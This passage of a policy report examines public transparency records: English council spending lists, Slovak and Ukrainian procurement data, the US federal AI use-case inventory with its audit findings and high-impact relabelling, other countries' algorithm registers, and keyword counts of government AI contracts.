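| Vague wording | Generic product codes and very short descriptions | The contract never turns up in a search |
| Favours after signing | Modifications and overruns | Officials accept poor work without recording it |
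| Collusion | Odd patterns in losing bids | The buyer publishes only the winner |

Officials can also learn how the tests work and avoid them. A Czech buyer who priced a contract at 17 million crowns would have avoided an open competition without adding to the spike just below the 20 million threshold. Szucs found that buyers would sacrifice more value when a connected firm was involved, so the most suspect contracts may be priced well below the threshold, where the test is weakest.

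Comparing two records kept for different purposes makes evasion harder. An official can easily skew an estimate, but paying a supplier usually leaves an entry in the accounts, and a payment without a matching contract notice shows that something is missing. Outsiders can't make this comparison when a UK supplier is paid in instalments too small to be published, but an auditor with access to the full accounts can.

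## Published records that few people used

A supplier paid in small instalments can be missing from the UK's national payment data, but not from the spending lists of English councils, which must publish nearly everything they spend above £500. The lists have been online since 2010, long enough to see who reads them.

### The armchair auditors

The government asked councils to publish their spending lists in 2010 and made publication compulsory in 2014. *Unless we change the way we think about transparency* (Frank, 2015) quotes the prime minister, David Cameron, promising "a whole army of effective armchair auditors" who would stop ministers wasting money. Eric Pickles, the minister for local government, announced the abolition of the Audit Commission, which oversaw council audits. According to Public Finance's *You and whose army?*, he said at the time that armchair auditors would do its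 work using the spending data.

The government soon issued a news release, *Armchair auditors pore over council spending data*, which reported more than 7,000 views of a web page that linked to the spending lists of 90 councils. That is about 78 views per council, and some of the visitors were probably journalists and council staff.

Ben Worthy, a political scientist at Birkbeck, University of London, measured use more carefully with freedom of information (FOI) requests, a survey and interviews. In an article republished by Talk Africa, he reports that council spending pages averaged 200 views. TheyWorkForYou, a website for following members of parliament, had 200,000 to 300,000 visits a month. The article does not give the period for the 200 views, and views and visits are different measures, but the gap is large. In his 2013 survey, 60% of councils said use of the data was low or very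 low.

Businesses were the largest group of users, and Worthy suggests they wanted information on tenders, contacts and competitors. Journalists were the next largest group and usually used the data in a short burst. Non-governmental organisations made up 5% of users. Worthy found 148 articles in regional newspapers that used the data between May 2010 and August 2012, or about five a month for the whole country. In many of them, reporters questioned odd small purchases.

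A few uses were more serious. Worthy told MPs, in the Public Administration Select Committee's *Oral evidence* (2013), about residents of Barnet, in north London, who challenged their council's plan to contract out many of its services. He also described a journalist who used Openly Local, an independent website that had collected many councils' lists, to compare what different councils had paid Southern Cross, a care home company. Worthy's page counts leave out readers like these and everyone who read the resulting story.

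*More open, more democratic or better at hiding?* (Worthy and Waugh, 2024), a later review, still describes the spending data as "very little used". Council officials and councillors were among the users, and the data may have helped them manage budgets. Even when something became public, it was unclear how a reader could hold a council to account for it, other than by voting or telling the press.

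### Official readers who also stayed away

The National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, criticised the wider transparency policy early on. It found that departments had met 23 of 25 publication promises but had not monitored the cost and did not properly understand how people used the data (Johnstone, 2012, *Ministers must monitor value for money of 'open data'*).

According to the National Audit Office's *Local government funding* (2014), the department responsible for councils told Parliament that a system of local checks, including the publication of spending over £500, made councils spend well. The auditors found it "not clear that the Department really knows" whether the system secured value for money. The department did not actively use councils' financial and performance data to find out, although the data existed for most councils. It had also become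 less able to compare councils, a task the Audit Commission used to perform.

Later that year, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found "no evidence" that armchair auditors were holding councils to account, according to UKAuthority's *Councils still obscuring data from armchair auditors*. The minister replied that "robust auditing" remained in place, but he was defending the professional auditors, who had never depended on the published lists.

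England may also have had fewer scandals to find than Slovakia or Ukraine, so a lack of exposures doesn't prove that scrutiny failed. But the lists would have made a scandal hard to spot. *Counting the pennies* (Goodrich, 2016), a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International UK, counts almost 63 million lines of English local spending from 2011 to 2015, or roughly 3,000 lines per month for each of 353 councils.

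Public bodies across central and local government published their payments on 318 websites, using 81,057 different column names. Only 0.75% of the payments included a company registration number, without which readers cannot be sure which firm received the money. One London borough blacked out details of 52% of its spending by value, compared with an average of 11% in the others.

Goodrich also describes an event at which university students tried to match tenders with contracts and payments, then look for signs of corruption such as overspending. One of them concluded, "You can't find malpractice with the tools that have been provided".

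Frank suggests another reason for the lack of interest, which is that the lists show what a council spends, whereas residents mostly care about what they get for it. A parent wants to know whether a school teaches well and has little use for its payroll. Frank interviewed staff and politicians at a council that had published more than 100 datasets, far more than the law required, but had made little effort to tell anyone about them. The council's leader compared the data to library books that nobody borrows for years until someone wants one.

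### Asking instead of browsing

The same councils receive many FOI requests. Worthy and Waugh cite an estimate of 467,000 requests to local government in 2017, and polls in which 10% to 15% of people said they had made a request to a public body. One set of requests revealed that Liverpool councillors had got parking fines cancelled, and two of them stepped down.

A person who makes a freedom of information (FOI) request already wants to know something, and the council has a legal duty to reply, but nobody has to reply to a resident who notices a strange payment in a published spreadsheet. Still, analysts often need FOI requests to make sense of published data. Spend Network, a company that collects public spending data, sent 156 FOI requests in three months of 2015 to clarify or obtain records that public bodies should have published.

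### Slovak contracts online

Slovakia publishes the contracts themselves, with no minimum value. Most public contracts there take effect only once they are online, so suppliers that want to enforce their contracts have a reason to check that buyers have published them. Central bodies published more than 780,000 contracts from 2011 to 2014 and municipalities published over a million more, according to the Center for Global Development's *Learning from Slovakia's Experience of Contract Publication* (2015). Compliance was uneven in borderline cases. Mondaq's *Publication duty endangering the validity of contracts* explains that the law's vague wording left companies with a small state shareholding unsure whether it covered them.

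People did look at the central register, which averaged 54,000 visits a month, according to the Open Society Foundations, a network of grant-making charities. That is about 650,000 visits a year, compared with roughly 195,000 new central contracts, although one visitor may open ten contracts or none. Šípoš (2016), of Transparency International Slovakia, estimates that 8% of the public, or 400,000 people, look at one or more contracts or invoices each year. Some were presumably checking a competitor's prices or a neighbour's job rather than watching for corruption.

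Journalists and campaigners used the records too. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Case Study*, based on interviews and questionnaires with campaigners, journalists, researchers, officials and a business association, found that groups such as Transparency International Slovakia had expanded their work because of the data. Mainstream media ran over 25% more stories about procurement than before the law. The register may not explain all of that increase, because the change of government and other procurement reforms of those years also gave journalists more to write about.

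The Open Contracting Partnership credits the law with exposing hospital scanners bought at double the normal price from a shell company linked to a senior politician. Scrutiny also led to the cancellation of contracts for expensive seafood, cognac and luxury cars. A review by the Open Government Partnership cites a newspaper report on hospitals that paid up to twice the proper price for the contrast agents used in medical scans. The report's headline begins "We will not comment", which suggests that the journalists got little or no answer.

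### Flagged tenders in Ukraine

Since 2015, Ukraine's public buyers have used Prozorro, an electronic system that publishes tenders in a standard format. On a companion platform, Dozorro, people can flag tenders they think are unfair, and a network of civic groups follows up the complaints.

Of the 21,000 tenders that the monitors flagged in three years, the Open Contracting Partnership counts 30%, or about 6,300, as "resolved", but it does not define the word. Buyers revised about 1,200 tenders, just under 6% of those flagged. If those revisions count as resolved, about four in five resolved cases ended without any change to the tender. In those cases, the buyer may have given a good explanation, or the monitors may have misread the rules.

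The figures come from open-contracting campaigners, and they don't show how many revisions the buyers would have made anyway, for example after a complaint from a rival bidder. Still, 1,200 revised tenders is far more than anyone has documented for the English lists. Nobody counts how often readers of those lists query a payment, so no comparable rate exists.

### What the three systems gave their readers

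| | English spending lists | Slovak contract register | Dozorro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable format | Poor: bare payments, in thousands of layouts | Better: full contracts, with central bodies' in one register | Good: standard tender records in one system |
| Reader with a motive | Mostly firms looking for business | Campaigners, journalists, some citizens | Organised monitors looking for faults |
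| Route for complaint | None attached to the data | Mainly the press | A flag on the tender |
| Duty on officials to respond | None attached to the data | To publish, but apparently not to explain | Partial at best, since 70% of flags were not resolved |

Format matters, but a good format alone doesn't ensure oversight. The most popular British data were the government's online crime maps, which are easy to read. Helen Margetts, of the Oxford Internet Institute, told the same committee of MPs that people used them heavily, perhaps to compare neighbourhoods before moving house. She saw much less evidence that this affected policing. FOI is less convenient, since a requester may wait weeks for an awkward document, but its disclosures have led to councillors losing their positions.

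A motivated reader and someone obliged to answer therefore seem to matter more than a polished website. Three countries are too few to prove this, especially since they differ in how much corruption there was to find. Academics and auditors with no stake in the policy studied the English lists, while most of the encouraging figures from Slovakia and Ukraine come from organisations that promote open contracting. An independent survey of Slovak users might be less encouraging.

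### Can unread records deter?

Supporters of the English rule could reply that the number of readers doesn't matter if officials behave better because somebody might look. Goodrich makes the related argument that open data may deter corruption better than it detects it, because a corrupt official who must report a payment may have to lie about it, and the lie may itself be illegal. This is plausible but hard to test, because a prevented theft leaves no record.

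Officials respond when they expect scrutiny from auditors, who have the skill to find problems and some power to cause trouble. Brazilian municipalities that learned of a higher audit risk cut waste and corruption before any auditor arrived, and Javanese villages stole less once an audit was certain. In Querétaro, permit officials knew that an outsider with no apparent power was reading their files, and at first treated them no differently. Officials would probably not respond to the mere possibility of such a reader either, though this evidence comes from one office and 100 applications.

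Adam and colleagues' study of Mexico, Paraguay and Slovakia comes closest to testing publication without readers. They regard it as measuring the effect of publishing data largely on its own, with users' skills and demand for the data held constant. If publication alone deters officials, the effect should appear quickly, because officials learn about a new rule before anyone has had time to use the data. They found no consistent effect within a year. This counts only mildly against the argument, because Mexican and Paraguayan officials had already been publishing much of the same information and so had little new to fear. Some measures improved in Slovakia, but other reforms and a change of government came at about the same time, so the study can't show how much publication contributed.

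The best evidence in favour of disclosure comes from the EU's bulk release of old contract notices. Officials used open bidding more after the release, though they may have been reacting to journalists, campaigners and regulators who actually read the notices.

The Slovak cases show the limits of deterrence. Officials signed contracts for cognac and luxury cars even though they knew the text would go online. Other officials may have decided against similar purchases, but no database can show how many.

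Records that few people read are also likely to deter less over time. Suppose an official would face a penalty worth 50 times the gain from a crooked payment. If the official believes the chance of being caught is 5%, the expected penalty is 2.5 times the gain, so the payment isn't worth the risk. If the official learns from experience that the chance is really 0.675%, as in the invented example at the start, the expected penalty falls to about a third of the gain. English councils could see the traffic on their own websites, and most of those in Worthy's survey already knew that hardly anyone was looking. However, the staff who run the website are not usually the ones who approve payments.

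The council leader's library comparison is a better defence. A published record can outlast the official's time in office, so a new administration, a prosecutor or a reporter with a tip may open it years later. Software could also make old records easier to search. Worthy, drawing on surveys of council FOI officers in 2025 and 2026, told Parliament in written evidence that some people now use AI to help write requests. Few do so yet, but the extra requests strain an already stretched system. People who read records years later also need them to be complete, and Goodrich found a council that had published three years of payments without dates.

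English councils began publishing their spending at different times, so researchers could have measured deterrence directly by checking whether prices or audit findings improved sooner in the councils that published first. By late 2010, 90 councils had published, and the others had until January 2011. Worthy's studies measured use of the data instead. A gap of a few months would also have left little time for an effect to show, and the councils that volunteered early may have had the least to hide.

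## Public inventories of AI systems in use

English councils published millions of payments that few people could interpret. The US government's public list of its AI systems is far shorter, with about 3,600 entries for 2025, and most entries describe what the system does. Reporters and researchers have read it closely. But agencies write the entries themselves and decide which systems to list and which count as risky.

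### How the federal inventory works

President Trump created the inventory requirement in a December 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI in government. Congress made it law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. The Biden administration added questions about risk, and the second Trump administration kept the inventory but changed the test for which systems count as risky.

The White House budget office (OMB) set the rules for the latest round in *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). Each agency had to send OMB its full list by 22 December 2025 and post a public version on its website by 28 January 2026. The list had to include AI that the agency was developing, buying, testing or using, whether its own staff or a contractor had built it. Retired systems stay on the list for one more year. Agencies can report 20 routine kinds of use together, such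 as drafting documents, writing code or unlocking phones by facial recognition.

An ordinary entry covers the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, its start date, its supplier and whether it involves personal information. For a deployed high-impact system, the agency must answer nine more questions about testing, an impact assessment, the possible effects on people, independent review, monitoring, staff training, a fail-safe, appeals, and feedback from users and the public.

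Seven of the form's nine questions are multiple choice. A reader can learn that an agency tested a facial recognition tool, but there is no question about how often the tool named the wrong person. The form also has no space for a price or a contract number, so entries are hard to match with data on AI spending.

The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies don't have to file an inventory, so OpenAI's $200 million military agreement would never appear. Other agencies leave out AI in national security systems and most basic and applied research. They can also keep an entry off the public list if freedom of information law would let them withhold it. OMB forbids agencies to withhold an entry to avoid embarrassment or to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking, but the public can't check whether they comply.

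The inventory therefore consists of a confidential report to OMB and a shorter public one. OMB also has power that public readers lack. Its memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the basis for the current rules, set the April 2026 deadline for safeguards on high-impact AI.

### What auditors found missing

GAO's 2023 review covered 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty of them had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI in total, and three reported none. GAO found complete information in 5 of the 20 inventories. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as not recording whether a system was still in development. Two inventories included systems that were not AI. Two months later, GAO checked the two cybersecurity uses on the Department of Homeland Security's list and found that one was not AI. Agencies were slow to carry out the recommendations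 in the 2023 review.

GAO's March 2026 audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, gives a better idea of what the public can't see, because the auditors could read the internal list. In June 2025 that list included 126 active uses of AI, up from 10 in August 2022. The IRS had marked 65 of them as too sensitive to publish or as exempt research. That left 61 for the public list, less than half of the AI uses the agency had in operation or development. The rules allow these exclusions, so they are not evidence of wrongdoing.

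The IRS's internal list also had flaws. GAO found at least one in 62 entries, and more than a quarter of all entries did not state the expected benefit. The IRS had started 43 uses of AI before it published its first inventory in August 2022 but did not add them to the internal list until 2023 or later. Work on a tool that looks for possible insider threats among users of IRS systems began in November 2022, but the IRS did not list it until June 2025.

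Other systems were missing altogether. The IRS had not listed the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, including with biometrics. It had also left out tools its criminal investigators used to gather information online. The officials responsible knew the agency had a process for overseeing AI, but they did not realise that it covered AI supplied by contractors.

As of May 2025, IRS procurement staff had not tried to review all existing contracts for AI. They had run some keyword searches using terms from OMB's guidance, but had not asked the agency's AI governance team which other terms to look for. They pointed out that contracts tend to describe the result an agency wants, not the technology, so a keyword search would miss some. But the agency already had software, listed on its AI inventory, that could search the full text of its contracts.

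After staff cuts, the IRS suspended its quality reviews of inventory entries in early 2025, and officials said they would rather receive a partial entry than none. That is reasonable for a short-staffed office, because busy teams may not file if the form is demanding. But it also means the inventory can become less informative as it gets longer.

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026). It published its first list, with seven uses, in March 2026, two months late. Yet the agency had used machine learning against pandemic loan fraud since at least 2021, as FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports, and had an internal list of 21 uses in 2024. SBA officials told GAO they could not determine why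 the agency had published nothing, citing missing documentation and staff turnover.

In September 2026 the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reported that even the new list left out a pilot project with Palantir to detect fraud in pandemic loans (FedScoop, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, 2026). The SBA signed the $300,000 deal in January, after the deadline for sending lists to OMB but before it published its own. The inspector general thought the pilot was high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed, even though the model might flag someone's loan as fraudulent.

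Auditors and outside critics can disagree about the same inventory. GAO found in February 2026 that Homeland Security's January list contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that the department and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had not met even the administration's minimal standards.

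Part of the difference may be that an agency can fill in a field without telling the reader much. For example, the Justice Department described the output of one FBI tool merely as "text", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump set off a surge of AI in the federal government*, which carries a Washington Post analysis.

### Why the totals differ

The most detailed study of the 2025 inventories is Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). It counts more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies, 69% more than in 2024. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives a similar total but covers 56 agencies and reports growth of 105%. The Washington Post made its own count in February, when some agencies had not yet published their inventories.

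| Count | Agencies | Uses in 2025 | Uses in 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings, April 2026 | 41 | More than 3,600 | About 2,130 (implied by the growth rate) | 69% |
| GovExec, April 2026 | 56 | 3,611 | 1,757 | 105% |
| Washington Post, February 2026 | 29 | 2,987 | 1,684 | 77% |

The growth rates differ mostly because they use different 2024 totals. OMB's summary of that year's lists, the *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, is dated 23 January 2025, so the figure of 1,757 probably comes from an earlier version that lacked some agencies' entries. The Post counted only active uses at the 29 agencies that had posted their lists by early February. The number of agencies may differ because OMB's rules also require a filing from agencies that use only routine commercial AI, so perhaps 56 agencies filed something and 41 of them described individual uses.

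About 70% is the better figure for growth in reported uses, but it overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's inventory went from 18 entries to 425. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that the agency's use of AI had not changed much and that it had begun to list research projects it previously left out. NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the government's increase. Without NASA, the total rose by about 50%.

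The rest of the increase also reflects both new systems and better reporting, as happened when Slovakia and Paraguay improved their procurement records. Nine agencies reported uses for the first time in 2025. At the IRS, where GAO had start dates, the growth came largely from new uses, since two-thirds of those on the June 2025 list had begun in the previous three years. Brookings notes that the totals exclude any AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team that the administration set up in 2025.

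### The high-impact label

Under the Biden administration's rules, agencies had to apply extra safeguards when AI served to "control or significantly influence" outcomes that affected people's rights or safety. OMB's 2025 memo replaced this test with the high-impact label, which applies when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with such effects.

The difference between significantly influencing a decision and being its principal basis matters most when AI sorts cases for people to review. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 tips, a model scores them, and staff read the 500 with the highest scores before deciding which to investigate. The model has significantly influenced the outcome, because nobody will read the other 9,500. But the agency can argue that the principal basis for each investigation was a staff member's own reading of the tip.

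OMB states in the memo that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, but agencies have treated human review as a reason not to classify systems as high-impact. Froude (2026) argues in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that Homeland Security relies on this reasoning and that it is a fallacy. For example, ICE uses a Palantir system that extracts addresses from records such as warrants to help deportation officers. ICE wrote in its inventory entry that the system should not be a "primary basis for enforcement actions" and that officers review the data.

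The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) also leaves final decisions on health care and benefits to its staff, yet it labelled 215 of its uses high-impact, nearly half of the government's 445. The label seems to depend largely on who applies the test. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

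In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

Brookings measured the effect of the new test by matching more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies had flagged about 207 of these as risky in 2024. In 2025, they labeled 175 of them high-impact and downgraded 32. Nine of the downgraded uses were for law enforcement at the Justice Department, including a system that triages threats for FBI field offices. For more than half of the downgrades, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Another eight uses gained a risk label for the first time.

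Downgrading existing systems explains only a small part of the change. OMB presumes that certain kinds of AI are high-impact, including many in law enforcement, but an agency can determine in writing that a particular use is not. Agencies did this for 110 uses on the 2025 lists, and FedScoop found that Homeland Security used the process heavily.

High-impact uses made up 12.3% of the 2025 total, compared with 16.5% for the equivalent Biden-era categories. If agencies had kept the label on all 110 uses, the share would have been 15.4%, though some of those uses might not have met the old test either. NASA's hundreds of research entries also lowered the percentage without making any system less risky.

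An agency that drops the label no longer has to run the required tests, obtain an independent review or answer the nine extra questions. The same incentive led Chilean buyers to avoid auctions. But not every relabelling is evasion. The Department of Energy removed the label from two versions of Microsoft's Copilot, and a general office assistant is probably not the principal basis for many decisions about people's rights. Relabelling the FBI's triage system is harder to excuse, because a threat it ranks low may get less human attention or get it too late.

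Even where agencies kept the high-impact label, their answers were often incomplete. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about risk. One blank answer is enough to put an entry in this group. If agencies had answered each of the nine questions 80% of the time, independently, about 87% of entries (1 − 0.8^9) would still have had a gap. The forms Brookings counted could therefore be mostly complete or mostly empty.

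The figure is probably out of date too. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place, and Brookings published its study on 15 April. Around the deadline, the VA completed all nine fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. But Friedler pointed out that the VA's 2025 entries contained less information about how it protected veterans than its 2024 entries did.

### Registers outside the US federal government

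New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and asks for something the federal inventory lacks, which is results. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses software to score or rank job applicants must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and must publish a summary. The main figure in the summary is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

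If the software passes 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city law sets no minimum, but a low ratio could help a rejected applicant who sues, so an employer with bad results has a reason not to publish them.

Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer with no report online is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

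In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, reported that New York City's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency relied mainly on complaints, and it had received two in two years.

California's inventory shows that a broader definition doesn't prevent underreporting if agencies still classify their own systems. A 2023 law required the state's technology department to list every high-risk automated system that state agencies use, including those that only assist human decisions with serious effects. CalMatters, a non-profit news site, reported in 2025 that nearly 200 state bodies had replied and none had declared such a system. Yet California's prisons use software to score how likely prisoners are to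 reoffend.

In the UK, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template in which public bodies explain how a tool works, who is responsible for it and how staff oversee it. The government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use it. In November 2024, the Guardian found that no department had registered a tool since the announcement. The government published a batch of records the following month, and the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025.

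The Dutch government opened a public algorithm register in December 2022, but government bodies had no general legal duty to use it. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, the national auditor, reported on AI at 70 central government bodies. These bodies disclosed 433 AI systems to the auditors, of which 5%, or about 22, were in the public register. The bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

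The Dutch figure is more useful than the British one because the auditors collected their own list, which gives a total to compare the register with. Nobody knows how many records the UK should have had in January 2025, so the count of 33 can't show how many are missing. These counts date from 2024 or 2025, and the registers may have grown since.

### Whether an entry has changed a system

The clearest changes to federal systems came around the April deadline for agencies to stop using high-impact AI that lacked the safeguards. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared their answers with their updated inventories.

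| Agency | What changed | Effect on the systems |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Moved four high-impact uses from "deployed" to "pre-deployment" or "retired" | Withdrawn from regular use, if the new status is accurate |
| State | Retired one of three high-impact uses, which had been a pilot | Ended, though a spokesperson said the department had decommissioned nothing |
| Labor | Paused or discontinued any use that fell short, by its own account | Ended or paused, number not given |
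| Environmental Protection Agency | Removed the high-impact label from a records system | No change reported |
| Energy | Removed the label from two Copilot uses | No change reported |
| Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no update in time | Unknown |

Homeland Security also posted its update late, in July (FedScoop, 2026). Officers at its immigration agencies had used a face-scanning app, Mobile Fortify, since May 2025, but the app first appeared on the public list in January 2026. It was still in use in April.

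The VA and the State Department apparently stopped using a handful of high-impact systems. OMB's order to stop non-compliant systems explains this better than scrutiny by outside readers does, because the changes came at the deadline. Brazilian municipalities responded similarly when they expected an audit.

The public lists let FedScoop check what officials told it. NASA's spokesperson said its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but the agency reported in the list that it was still developing monitoring plans and had not completed an independent review. The reporter found a problem, but oversight also requires fixing it, and there is no sign that NASA did so because of the article.

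Waivers may become more important than the inventory entries. OMB lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a safeguard for a specific system after a written risk assessment, and the agency must publish a summary. FedScoop found hardly any waivers in April. A Homeland Security policy adopted in October 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI directive, including the list of prohibited uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026).

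It is hard to find even one case in which an auditor, legislator, court or journalist read an inventory entry and then got the system changed or stopped. Auditors have mostly found systems that were missing from the inventories instead. After GAO noticed that ID.me was missing, the IRS added two entries for the company's AI. The SBA's inspector general complained that the Palantir pilot had no entry.

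Legislators responded to the SBA's failures by asking for more disclosure. FedScoop reported in May 2026 that the House Small Business Committee had unanimously approved a bill that would require a yearly report to Congress on the agency's use of AI. The *SBA AI Adoption Reporting Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), also a bill, would order the agency to carry out GAO's recommendation to set up procedures for publishing its inventory. The SBA paused all its AI in March 2025 to review its compliance with new executive orders, a year before it published any list, so the pause was not a response to a published inventory.

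Some effects of public inventories may have gone unnoticed. Agencies rarely explain why they drop a system, and a lawsuit that began with an inventory entry could take years to reach a ruling. Officials may also have abandoned a tool to avoid listing it, in which case it would never have appeared in the records.

The inventory requirement has been more useful to people inside government than to the public. An agency compiling its list may discover AI that its own overseers did not know about, as the IRS did. Auditors can also check whether an agency has met its legal duty to list its systems. After GAO asked why seven tools used by IRS criminal investigators were missing and OMB clarified its rules, the investigators planned to submit them to the internal inventory. The public may never see those entries because the investigators consider the details sensitive.

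## What contract records show about government AI purchases

A contract record gives the price and the supplier, but it often doesn't show whether the purchase involved AI. An entry in the federal AI inventory describes a system but not its price. The Department of Defense doesn't have to file an inventory, so contract records are the main public source on its AI purchases.

### What a record contains

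In September 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates deals that other agencies can use, agreed with OpenAI on a 27-month discount for ChatGPT. Agencies pay half the usual price per token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. They don't have to place a minimum order or commit to any spending (Jamison, 2026, *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access*).

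The agreement alone adds nothing to the spending totals. Spending appears only when the department places an order, either directly with OpenAI or through a reseller or a cloud company's online marketplace. The contract record names the firm that the department pays, so a search for "OpenAI" may miss an order placed through a reseller. If the department pays through its cloud account, ChatGPT may be one item on a much larger computing bill.

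A typical record includes a short description, the dates, the obligated and potential value, the contract type, an industry code, and whether firms competed for the contract. It doesn't show how many people use the software, what tasks they use it for, or whether it works.

None of these fields reliably marks a purchase as AI. The most common industry code among known AI contracts is for "professional, scientific, and technical services", which also covers lawyers, accountants and engineers. A dedicated AI label would be hard to apply consistently, because AI can be the whole purchase or one feature of a medical scanner. The official who fills in the form may not know that the product includes AI.

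### Counting contracts by keyword

Analysts look for AI purchases by searching contract descriptions. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a report for the Brookings Institution, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) found 1,743 new federal contracts whose descriptions included "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The contracts came from 28 agencies and had start dates from September 2023 to March 2026.

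This method misses contracts that describe a result rather than a technology, and IRS procurement staff said theirs tend to do that. It can also pick up unrelated abbreviations, such as "AI/AN", which health agencies use for American Indian and Alaska Native people. The published method doesn't mention a check for these.

Comparing the contracts with the inventories gives a rough idea of how much the search misses. Outside the Department of Defense, the search found 424 contracts at 27 agencies, while the 2025 inventories list more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies. One contract can support several uses, and agencies build some tools themselves, but the search probably also missed many purchases whose descriptions didn't mention AI.

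Keyword counts can also exaggerate growth if contract descriptions mention AI more often as the term becomes fashionable. Suppose the government signs 1,000 AI contracts in one period and 1,500 in the next, and the share of their descriptions that mention AI rises from 40% to 80%. A keyword search would find 400 contracts and then 1,200, so the count would triple while the actual number of contracts rose by half.

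### Why the two totals differ

The contracts in the 2026 report had an obligated value of $7.2 billion and a potential value of $91.8 billion. The gap between the two has widened since the researchers began counting.

| Report | Start dates of new contracts | Obligated value | Potential value | Obligated as a share of potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | October 2016 to January 2022 | $261 million | $355 million | 74% |
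| 2024 | January 2022 to September 2023 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 15% |
| 2026 | September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 8% |

Most of the potential value is in contracts that set a spending ceiling and price each order separately. If the Navy places a first order for $20 million under a $1 billion ceiling, it adds $20 million to the total ordered and $1 billion to the total potential value.

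A few contracts with large ceilings can make up most of the total. In 2025 the US Army signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years, and nine agreements of that size would nearly equal the $91.8 billion total. If several firms share one ceiling and each firm's record lists the full amount, adding up the records counts that amount several times.

The obligated total is the better guide to spending, though it measures commitments, not payments. The potential total is still useful to overseers because it shows how much more officials could buy under existing contracts. Firms without one of those contracts usually can't bid for the orders, so outsiders may not examine those orders closely.

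Defence accounted for $90.7 billion of the potential value, or 98.9%, but only 76% of the contracts. The other 27 agencies together accounted for about $1.1 billion. Defence's share of the money already committed could be quite different, since defence agencies may set higher ceilings on their contracts.

Several of the published growth figures need checking. Denford and colleagues report that obligated value rose by 966% between the 2024 and 2026 reports. A rise of 966% means that the new total is 10.66 times the old one:

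$7.2 billion ÷ 10.66 ≈ $675 million

That matches the 2024 figure. But a later Brookings article by the same researchers, *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (2026), gives the starting point as $355 million, the potential value from the 2022 report. That would make the rise about 1,930%. Their post on IBM's website, *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, uses the correct $675 million.

The May report also puts the rise in the potential value of defence contracts at 1,605%. This can't be right, because the total rose by 1,912% and defence's share of it grew. Defence went from $4.3 billion to $90.7 billion, a rise of about 2,000%.

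The 2024 report also covers a shorter period, about 20 months of new contracts compared with about 30 in the 2026 report. If each total includes only that period's contracts, the nearly elevenfold rise in total obligated value is about a sevenfold rise per month.

### British contracts without competition

Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026) reports that British public bodies had signed more than 280 AI deals without competition, and another 42 with only limited competition, since Labour took office in July 2024. Good Law Project is a campaign group that brings legal cases, and its figures come from Sell to State, a company that analyses procurement data.

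UK law did not require a tender for 60% of the contracts in the data, because they were too small. If that share applies to the 280 deals, about 168 were below the limit, which for a local council is £207,720. Even if each was worth that much, they would total about £35 million, or 7% of the £500 million. Most of the money was therefore probably in the larger deals, though this is only an approximation because some defence contracts have higher limits.

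The campaign group says the rules let buyers award contracts worth millions without competition, citing a limit of £5,193,000. That limit is for defence and security works, meaning construction, so it would rarely apply to software.

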